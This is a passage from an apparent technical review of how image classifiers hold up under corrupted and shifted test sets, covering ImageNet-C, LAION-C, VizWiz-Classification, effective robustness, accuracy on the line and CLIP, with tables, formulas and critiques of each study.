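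where the average is over random examples c of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training alteration because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had it.

They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Networks therefore usually made fewer mistakes on a corruption if their training had included something similar, though brightness was an exception.

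If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should be smaller on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates without dividing them by AlexNet's.

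| Training of the ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| With square patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| With Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| With AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

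Adding patches of noise to training images helped as much as AugMix on ImageNet-C but hardly at all on the new set. Methods that altered the images in more varied ways kept more of their benefit. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as a larger training set or a newer design, did not perform consistently worse on the new set, so it is not simply harder.

The choice of corruptions still matters a lot. If Mintun and colleagues had left out two of their ten corruptions, the network trained on noise patches would have had an error of 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network. They compare ImageNet-C to a test set with only 15 examples, and point out that ImageNet-C's four tuning corruptions are too similar to the main ones to be an independent check. This problem is still relevant because *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes altering the training images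 as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

### Fog that depends on distance

ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore how far away things are. Real fog hides a distant tree more than a nearby dog, and a camera that moves sideways blurs the dog more than the tree. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, introduced 20 corruptions, most of which take the distance of each pixel into account. For fog, they use a standard optical formula:

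I = R × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

R is the pixel's original colour, A is the colour of the light in the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the thickness of the fog. t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If β is 0.1 per metre, t is 61% for a dog five metres away and 5% for a tree 30 metres away.

To imitate motion blur, the program turns the photograph into points in space, moves a virtual camera past them and combines the views. To imitate a camera focused at one distance, the program divides the scene into layers and blurs each according to its distance from the layer in focus. With a full 3D model of a scene, it can also move the camera until one object hides another.

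ImageNet photographs don't record how far away objects are, so Kar and colleagues used a model to estimate the distances. To check this approach, they corrupted scenes with known distances twice, once using the estimates and once using the true values. A vision model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. The researchers also compared their focus effect with that of Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. The errors had a correlation of 0.80, a closer match than with ImageNet-C's defocus blur. These checks are useful, but the After Effects comparison tested a model that estimates which way surfaces face, not a classifier, and After Effects itself only imitates a real lens.

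Classifiers showed broadly similar trends on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, the ImageNet version of the new corruptions. However, adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that gains depend on which corruptions the test includes.

### Photographs with real flaws

To check realism more directly, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and built Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. Four changes that had improved results on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs: larger models, pretraining, more varied training images, and added attention layers, which help a network relate distant parts of a picture. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix did best. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a reasonable stand-in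 for real corruptions.

This is good evidence about blur, but blur accounts for only four of the 15 corruptions. The photographs may also be less blurry than those a working system receives, since people presumably post a blurry picture only if they still think it is worth seeing.

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, by Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, introduces VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Blind people took the photographs with their phones and sent them to sighted helpers to find out what they showed. Three workers labelled each photograph, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. More than a third of the photographs have several labels, and a classifier's answer is correct if it matches any of them.

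Earlier annotators had also recorded flaws for 7,147 of the photographs. The table counts a flaw if at least two of five people reported it, and one photograph can have several.

| Flaw | Photographs | Share | Closest corruption in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 53% | None |
| Blur | 2,528 | 35% | The four kinds of blur |
| Rotated view | 1,112 | 16% | None |
| Too bright | 320 | 4% | Brightness |
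| Too dark | 287 | 4% | Noise, which often comes with low light |
| Something in the way | 169 | 2% | Snow and frost, to some extent |

ImageNet-C includes no corruption that resembles two of the three most common flaws. It also gives every corruption equal weight, so noise makes up a fifth of the score. The annotators had no separate option for noise, so their records don't show how common it is in these photographs.

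Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers and found that they performed poorly on flawed images. Their method may understate the problem. Of the set's 7,147 photographs, they count 3,949 as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 are in both groups. This can happen when two annotators see a flaw and two others see none. The set also leaves out some of the worst pictures, because it includes a photograph only if at least two of five people mentioned the same ImageNet class when describing it.

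### Testing people on the same images

ImageNet-C has no accompanying measurements of human performance. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected these for 17 other sets of altered images. Five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised images and cue-conflict images. The other twelve contain photographs altered by, for example, adding noise, lowering contrast, rotating the picture, swapping colours or removing fine detail.

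Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in total. As in the earlier tests of shape and texture, they saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad classes. People might do better with a longer look, but the short display leaves the brain little time to re-examine the picture, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process each image in a single pass.

Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on the same pictures. Model accuracy exceeded human accuracy on 12 of the 17 sets, but people still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and pictures without fine detail. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people on average across all the sets.

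Some results again depended on how researchers had altered the training images. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method for learning without labels, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks did just as well when trained on labelled images with the same alterations.

The images, the human answers and a Python toolbox called modelvshuman are public. A researcher can add a new model to the toolbox and get a report of more than 15 pages comparing the model with people.

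### Error consistency

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Error consistency measures whether they get the same images right and wrong more often than chance would produce. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

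Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 images with these results.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 12 images, so pₒ is 0.74. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so pₑ is 0.62. This gives κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

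The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that are each 95% accurate and never fail on the same image. They still agree on 90% of images, but κ is slightly below zero.

On the sketches, most models failed on much the same images, whatever their design, while people made different mistakes. A few models with very large training sets, including CLIP, made errors more like people's. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were ahead, but not on the other 12.

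A difference in accuracy also limits κ. In the example above, κ would have been only 0.74 even if the model had failed on all 20 images that the person got wrong. When a model is much more accurate than people, a low κ is partly due to the model making fewer errors than they do.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar images. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A model trained on such a collection may do well on blur and noise because it has seen plenty of both. They therefore designed LAION-C with six distortions they expected to be very rare on the web.

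| Distortion | What the program does | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture with short, coloured line segments | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Scatters squares, circles and stars over the picture | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
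| Stickers | Scatters small pieces of other photographs over the picture | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | Brightness changes from 50 up to 255 |

The set has 16 broad classes with 273 ImageNet validation photographs each. Each photograph is distorted in six ways at five strengths, which makes 131,040 images. Li and colleagues checked the photographs by hand and removed any that showed objects from two of the classes.

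The LAION-C paper measures how unusual its images are with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's features for two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the paper's claim that LAION-C is less like web images than ImageNet-C. But some of each distance may come from what the photographs show rather than from the distortions. Comparing LAION with undistorted ImageNet photographs would help separate the two.

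The next table compares people with models, with results averaged over the five distortion strengths. The last two columns show a large vision transformer before and after Li and colleagues trained it on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Transformer before | Transformer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
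| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Extra training raised the transformer's accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0% even at the strongest level of vertical lines, which confirms that the task is possible. But the transformer may have learned clues that no person would use, so its scores don't show how many of the objects people can recognise.

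### How the best models beat people

The human results come from 19 students who gave 600 answers each. Each student saw one distortion in the first half of the session and another in the second, so only about six students saw each distortion, and "best person" refers to different people in different rows. Each person's score on a distortion is based on 300 answers, so chance alone can shift it by five or six points. The best people and the best models score about the same on the first three distortions, but the models score clearly higher on the other three.

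Li and colleagues tested 58 models. The best, a version of the large vision transformer EVA, averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for people. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Two general-purpose chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, but both date from 2024 and are several generations old.

At the strongest level, the sticker and shape distortions both cover more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think the models probably use the visible bits of background, such as water around a boat, so their lead on these distortions doesn't necessarily mean that they recognise the hidden objects better. Li and colleagues also suggest that the EVA models benefit from being trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. If so, these models had already learned to cope with hidden regions, although the distortions themselves were new to them.

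The models also made different mistakes from people, with κ no higher than about 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models succeed by different strategies, which is plausible since they probably used the background. But differences in accuracy may partly explain the low κ. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person scored 53.1% and the best EVA model 97.2%. With scores that far apart, κ over all those images could not exceed about 0.06, even if the person had also failed on every image the model got wrong.

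### What artificial distortions can predict

Li and colleagues deliberately chose images that no ordinary camera produces, such as mosaics made from other photographs, because training sets drawn from the web probably already include every realistic corruption. They want to estimate how a model would handle something nobody anticipated, so the test has to contain something unfamiliar.

Results on LAION-C and ImageNet-C are partly related. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so they put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Some general ability therefore seems to help with both, though it may largely reflect bigger models and more training data. Neither ranking measures how well models work in use, and finding out whether scores on synthetic shifts predict scores on natural ones requires comparing many models on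 many test sets.

When a classifier's intended use is known, photographs from that use test it better than artificial distortions do. The developer of an app for blind people would learn more from VizWiz-Classification, where poor framing is the most common flaw, than from LAION-C's checkerboard patterns. LAION-C is more useful for checking whether a model that does well on blur and noise also does well on distortions absent from its training data.

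LAION-C's six distortions are a small sample. BEiT-v2, another transformer that learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, scored 43.8% on stickers, the second-highest among the models with published results. On geometric shapes, which also cover the object with clutter, it scored only 11.8%, below a ResNet-50 and not far above the 6% expected from guessing. A good average on LAION-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will cope with a particular new problem, such as glare on a windscreen.

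## What hundreds of models show across the test sets

Taori and colleagues gave the example of two classifiers, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the larger drop but is still more accurate on the shifted set, so the accuracy gap alone is a poor way to rank models. To compare models fairly, we need results from many of them to estimate what accuracy to expect on the shifted set for a given accuracy on the standard one.

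### Effective and relative robustness

In Taori and colleagues' formula, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets, and β(x) is the acc₂ expected from an ordinary model whose acc₁ is x. An ordinary model is one trained only on ImageNet's usual training set, without any technique meant to make it more robust.

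To find β, they plot the ordinary models' shifted accuracy against their standard accuracy and fit a straight line. They first convert each accuracy p to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The points fit a straight line better on this scale, and the line cannot predict an accuracy above 100%.

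A line through just two models shows how this works. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the original study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Converting these four numbers to logits and drawing a line through the two points gives

logit(β(x)) ≈ 0.91 × logit(x) − 0.48

This predicts 69% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a classifier with 80% standard accuracy, and 82% for one with 90%. If the shifted set in the opening example were ImageNetV2, the first classifier would have an effective robustness of about +6 points and the second about −6.

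One of the most accurate models in the study was an EfficientNet-L2 trained with 300 million extra images, which scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The two-point line predicts that it would score 79.6% on ImageNetV2, and the full fit to all the ordinary models predicts 79.7%. It scored 80.8%, so ρ, measured from the full fit, is 1.1 points. Without the logit scale, a straight line through the same two models would have predicted 78.0% and made the model look more than twice as robust.

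A model can have a high ρ and still be a poor choice. A ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet has a ρ of 1.4 on ImageNetV2, but its standard accuracy is 60.2% instead of the usual 76.1%, so it recognises roughly 14 points fewer of the ImageNetV2 photographs than an ordinary ResNet-50 does. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f′ is the model f after some change to its training or design. A useful change should make both ρ and τ positive.

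Some researchers use "effective robustness" for a different quantity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. On ImageNetV2, that ratio is 0.78 for AlexNet and 0.87 for the best early model, although both lie close to the trend line. This difference matters less in that paper because it compares models with matched standard accuracy, but the ratios are not comparable with ρ.

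### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which took a billion predictions. They list 78 ordinary models, 86 that use a technique for improving robustness and 30 trained on much more data, although these add up to 194, not 204. Most conditions are corruptions at various strengths. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

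Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well, except on the adversarially filtered ImageNet-A, where the relationship was not linear. Among ordinary models, a linear fit explained practically all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on single frames from YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's less well. New architectures had improved accuracy on shifted images, but only by about as much as their higher standard accuracy would predict.

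Most techniques for improving robustness did not lift models above the line either. Among fairly accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on extra data, though extra data did not help every model.

| Model | Extra training images | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs from 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion from Instagram | 82.7% | +1.59 |
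| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million from a Google collection | 88.3% | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| ResNet-101, a wider version | The full ImageNet collection | 84.8% | −1.35 |

The gains are small. An EfficientNet-L2 exactly on the line would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the real one lost 7.5.

Taori and colleagues also trained networks on less data, keeping between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images, or only 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. This changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness. More images of the same kind therefore seem to move a model along the line but not above it. This may not hold for collections larger than ImageNet, which the experiment could not test.

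The video sets show why ρ should be reported with τ. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a model gets credit for a frame only if it is also right on up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Networks trained against tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes beat the trend on this test by an average of 6.7 points (ρ). But among ResNet-50s, this training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points (τ), because it reduced their standard accuracy so much.

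### Do gains on corruptions carry over?

Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts, which would be useful because corrupting photographs is much easier than collecting new ones. Among models that used extra data or robustness techniques, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. For robustness to adversarial pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05.

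For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix does far better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on corrupted photographs, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 is −0.1, less than a point above the ordinary network's −0.8.

The correlation may be weak partly because there is little real variation in ρ to predict on ImageNetV2. Nearly all the models have a ρ between −1.4 and 2.1, and chance alone can shift a score on 10,000 photographs by almost a point. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, where several training methods beat the trend by about five points, the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.52. It was 0.61 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but −0.01 on ObjectNet.

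### The dispute over renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R partly to challenge this conclusion. They found that DeepAugment and AugMix improved performance on renditions, and called this "clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help" with natural shifts.

Taori and colleagues had made a slightly weaker claim, that existing techniques gave little or no improvement on the natural shifts then available. They responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection, and the new results partly supported Hendrycks and colleagues.

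| Model | ρ on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on extra data | 29.1 |
| Network trained against misleading pixel changes, with layers that remove noise from its features | 22.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 10.2 |
| EfficientNet trained partly on misleading pixel changes (AdvProp) | 7.5 |

These values are many times larger than any on ImageNetV2. The AdvProp model has the lowest ρ in the table, but it started from a more accurate network, so its 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R is the highest of any model without extra data. The best model's extra training data may have included renditions.

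Across all models with extra data or robustness techniques, robustness to corruptions was again only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R (r = 0.35). But among models that used a robustness technique other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. In that group, a model that is more robust to corruptions is probably also more robust to renditions.

The Hendrycks and Taori teams agree on most of the measurements. DeepAugment helps on renditions, but Taori and colleagues found that it gives no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Altering the training images also hardly helped on the images of French shop fronts that Hendrycks and colleagues used. "Natural" shift seems too broad a category to predict what will help. DeepAugment changes textures and colours, as artists do in renditions, but ImageNetV2 photographs have the same kinds of texture as ImageNet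 ones.

### Choosing corruptions that predict more

If some corruptions resemble natural shifts more than others, a better selection might predict robustness to those shifts better than ImageNet-C does. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps. For example, if training on noise helps a network with blurred images a quarter as much as training on blur does, and training on blur helps with noise a third as much as training on noise does, the overlap is the average of the two fractions, about 0.29.

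They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories, including blurs, changes in lighting, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories.

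Next, they drew thousands of random selections and compared the models' average loss on each selection with their loss on natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations, along with those for ImageNet-C and for the selection that Laugros and colleagues built with their method.

| Natural test set | Six corruptions from two categories | Six corruptions from six categories | Eighteen corruptions from six categories | ImageNet-C | Their selection |
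|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Spreading the same number of corruptions over more categories helped on every test set. Compared with ImageNet-C, the new selection of corruptions was clearly better for renditions and ImageNet-A, about equal for ObjectNet, and worse for ImageNetV2.

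Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which is fair only if the models have similar standard accuracy. They report that theirs do, but their models range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt trained on Instagram images, which score 69.8% and 84.2% in Taori and colleagues' tests. More accurate models tend to lose less on both kinds of test, which alone would produce a high correlation. Repeating the comparison with effective robustness would be useful.

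### Accuracy on the line

The straight line also appears outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several image tasks. They used the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale but based on the normal distribution.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
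| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

When accuracy on the shifted test sets was plotted against accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, older methods, such as comparing a picture with its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

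Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. Imagine each picture as a point in a space with d dimensions. The pictures of two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to some direction θ of length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so

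probit of standard accuracy = θ·μ/σ

The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where β is now just a number and Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γσ. This gives

probit of shifted accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of standard accuracy + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction. If the classifier learned nothing about Δ in training, then θ·Δ is close to zero, which leaves a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a standard accuracy of 90% becomes 81.5%, and 80% becomes 72.2%.

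Real pictures do not form round clouds, but the model also suggests when the line should fail. It should fail when a classifier's training data contained information about the shift, which could explain why extra data sometimes lifts a classifier above the line. It should also fail when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Ordinary Gaussian noise does this because it adds the same spread in every direction, while real pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. On CIFAR-10 with such noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same directions as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93, as the model predicts.

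The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of microscope images in which models must detect tumour tissue and the shifted images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

### When better models do worse

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital can even fall as standard accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. Nearly every network showed this tendency across its retrained versions. The differences in standard accuracy were tiny, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers, using a penalty to make them rely on different features. These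 covered a wider range of standard accuracy and showed the downward trend clearly, along with an upward trend among the weaker versions.

A classifier can gain on the standard test and lose on the shifted one when it relies more on a clue that helps on the first set of images and misleads on the second. Relying more on backgrounds, for example, will have this effect if the shifted test set swaps the usual backgrounds of two classes.

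Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed cases where shifted accuracy falls as standard accuracy rises because of the models they chose. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line instead of downward trends, with equal standard accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy. They also found inverse trends on four of five further datasets. In these cases, a developer who picks the version with the highest standard accuracy, as many do, would discard the versions that perform best on the shifted images.

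### Reversals inside an average

Camelyon17 has only two classes, so one misleading clue can affect most of its images. In a more varied test set, a clue may mislead models on some images and help them on others, and the overall trend can hide this. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for the images on which clues mislead models. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. They then used a program to search for the subset of shifted images on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with standard accuracy, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

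| Shifted images | Total | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Photographs from a new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Sketches from PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation was 0.86 on all the X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones. The wildlife subset included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures.

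PACS is the dataset closest to the ImageNet test sets, and its reversed subset is small. Even so, the correlation is 0.81 over all the sketches but about zero on a selected 60% of them. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the upward trend "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of image, which is consistent with how much the datasets vary.

The search for low correlations will tend to find some by chance, but chance cannot easily explain subsets that also reverse the trend for new models. Random subsets kept the upward trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so general difficulty isn't the explanation either. Wrong labels might explain some cases. If a wolf is labelled "husky", a weak classifier may mistakenly answer "husky" and be marked right, while a good one answers "wolf" and is marked wrong. Looking at the most-misclassified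 images would not reveal these errors, because weak models often give the answer that matches the wrong label.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a test set on which the line holds does not test whether models rely on misleading clues. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable shift has to reverse those clues or make them much less reliable. ImageNetV2 does neither, since its photographs come from the same website as ImageNet's and show objects in the same surroundings. This is not a flaw in a set built to check for overfitting, but it means the near-perfect line is little evidence of how models handle misleading backgrounds. ObjectNet is harder to reconcile with the argument, because its rooms were randomly assigned and the line still accounts for 95% of the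 variation. Perhaps more accurate models also depend less on the background, or enough other clues remain useful.

The line is also less reliable for some ImageNet test sets than for others. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared models that learned from images without labels. Their ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, sketches and adversarially filtered photographs. Small gains on ImageNet are therefore poor evidence of gains on the last three.

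Misleading clues are also a problem for methods that estimate a model's accuracy under shift without labels, for example from how often models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail on datasets where a class and some other attribute usually occur together. They worked much better within single classes of PACS, which lack such a strong link.

### Correlation across models and causes

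Among the synthetic shifts that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness to brightness changes was the best single predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56. But training on brighter pictures did not clearly help. A ResNet-50 trained that way had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for an ordinary ResNet-50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

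The same pattern held for colour saturation and video. Training on pictures with altered saturation cut a network's accuracy loss on such pictures from 12% to 1%. Its loss on the video test, which counts the worst of several neighbouring frames, fell only from 19% to 18%. An earlier study had reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness on video, but it had not fully corrected for standard accuracy, which raises both.

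Existing models differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely isolates one cause. The EfficientNet-L2 and the ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images have ρ values of 1.11 and −0.23, respectively. They differ in design, size and how they used those images, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Many of the 204 models are also closely related. Three, for example, are versions of one network with slightly different filters. Related models tend to make similar errors, so the collection provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

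Miller and colleagues trained their own models and changed one thing at a time, so their results on training time and the amount of data are stronger evidence about causes. To answer more of the question about extra data this way, a researcher would have to train one network in the same way on several collections of equal size, and know how many sketches, paintings and odd viewpoints each contains.

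## Test sets that resemble web-scale training data

Sketches are unusual for a classifier trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but one trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen many. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch therefore means that the first classifier can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, but the second may score well because it already knows the style. Most research on whether such familiarity explains high scores has used CLIP, which scored far higher than earlier models on the natural test sets.

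### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's web page about the model, the training task is to predict which of 32,768 randomly chosen text snippets belongs to a given image. Training with a contrastive loss pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

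To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text network turns each prompt into a vector. CLIP then compares the image's vector v with the prompt vectors t. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, give the formula:

probability of class y = exp(cos(v, t_y) / γ) / Σₖ exp(cos(v, tₖ) / γ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and γ is a number learned in training that controls how much small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. Suppose γ is 0.01 and there are only two classes. If an image has a cosine of 0.30 with the dog prompt and 0.28 with the cat prompt, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 88%.

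Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP's training data may still include pictures of those classes, or pictures in the same styles as the test set.

### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The two models have the same accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, so any difference in their accuracy on a shifted set is also a difference in effective robustness.

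| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
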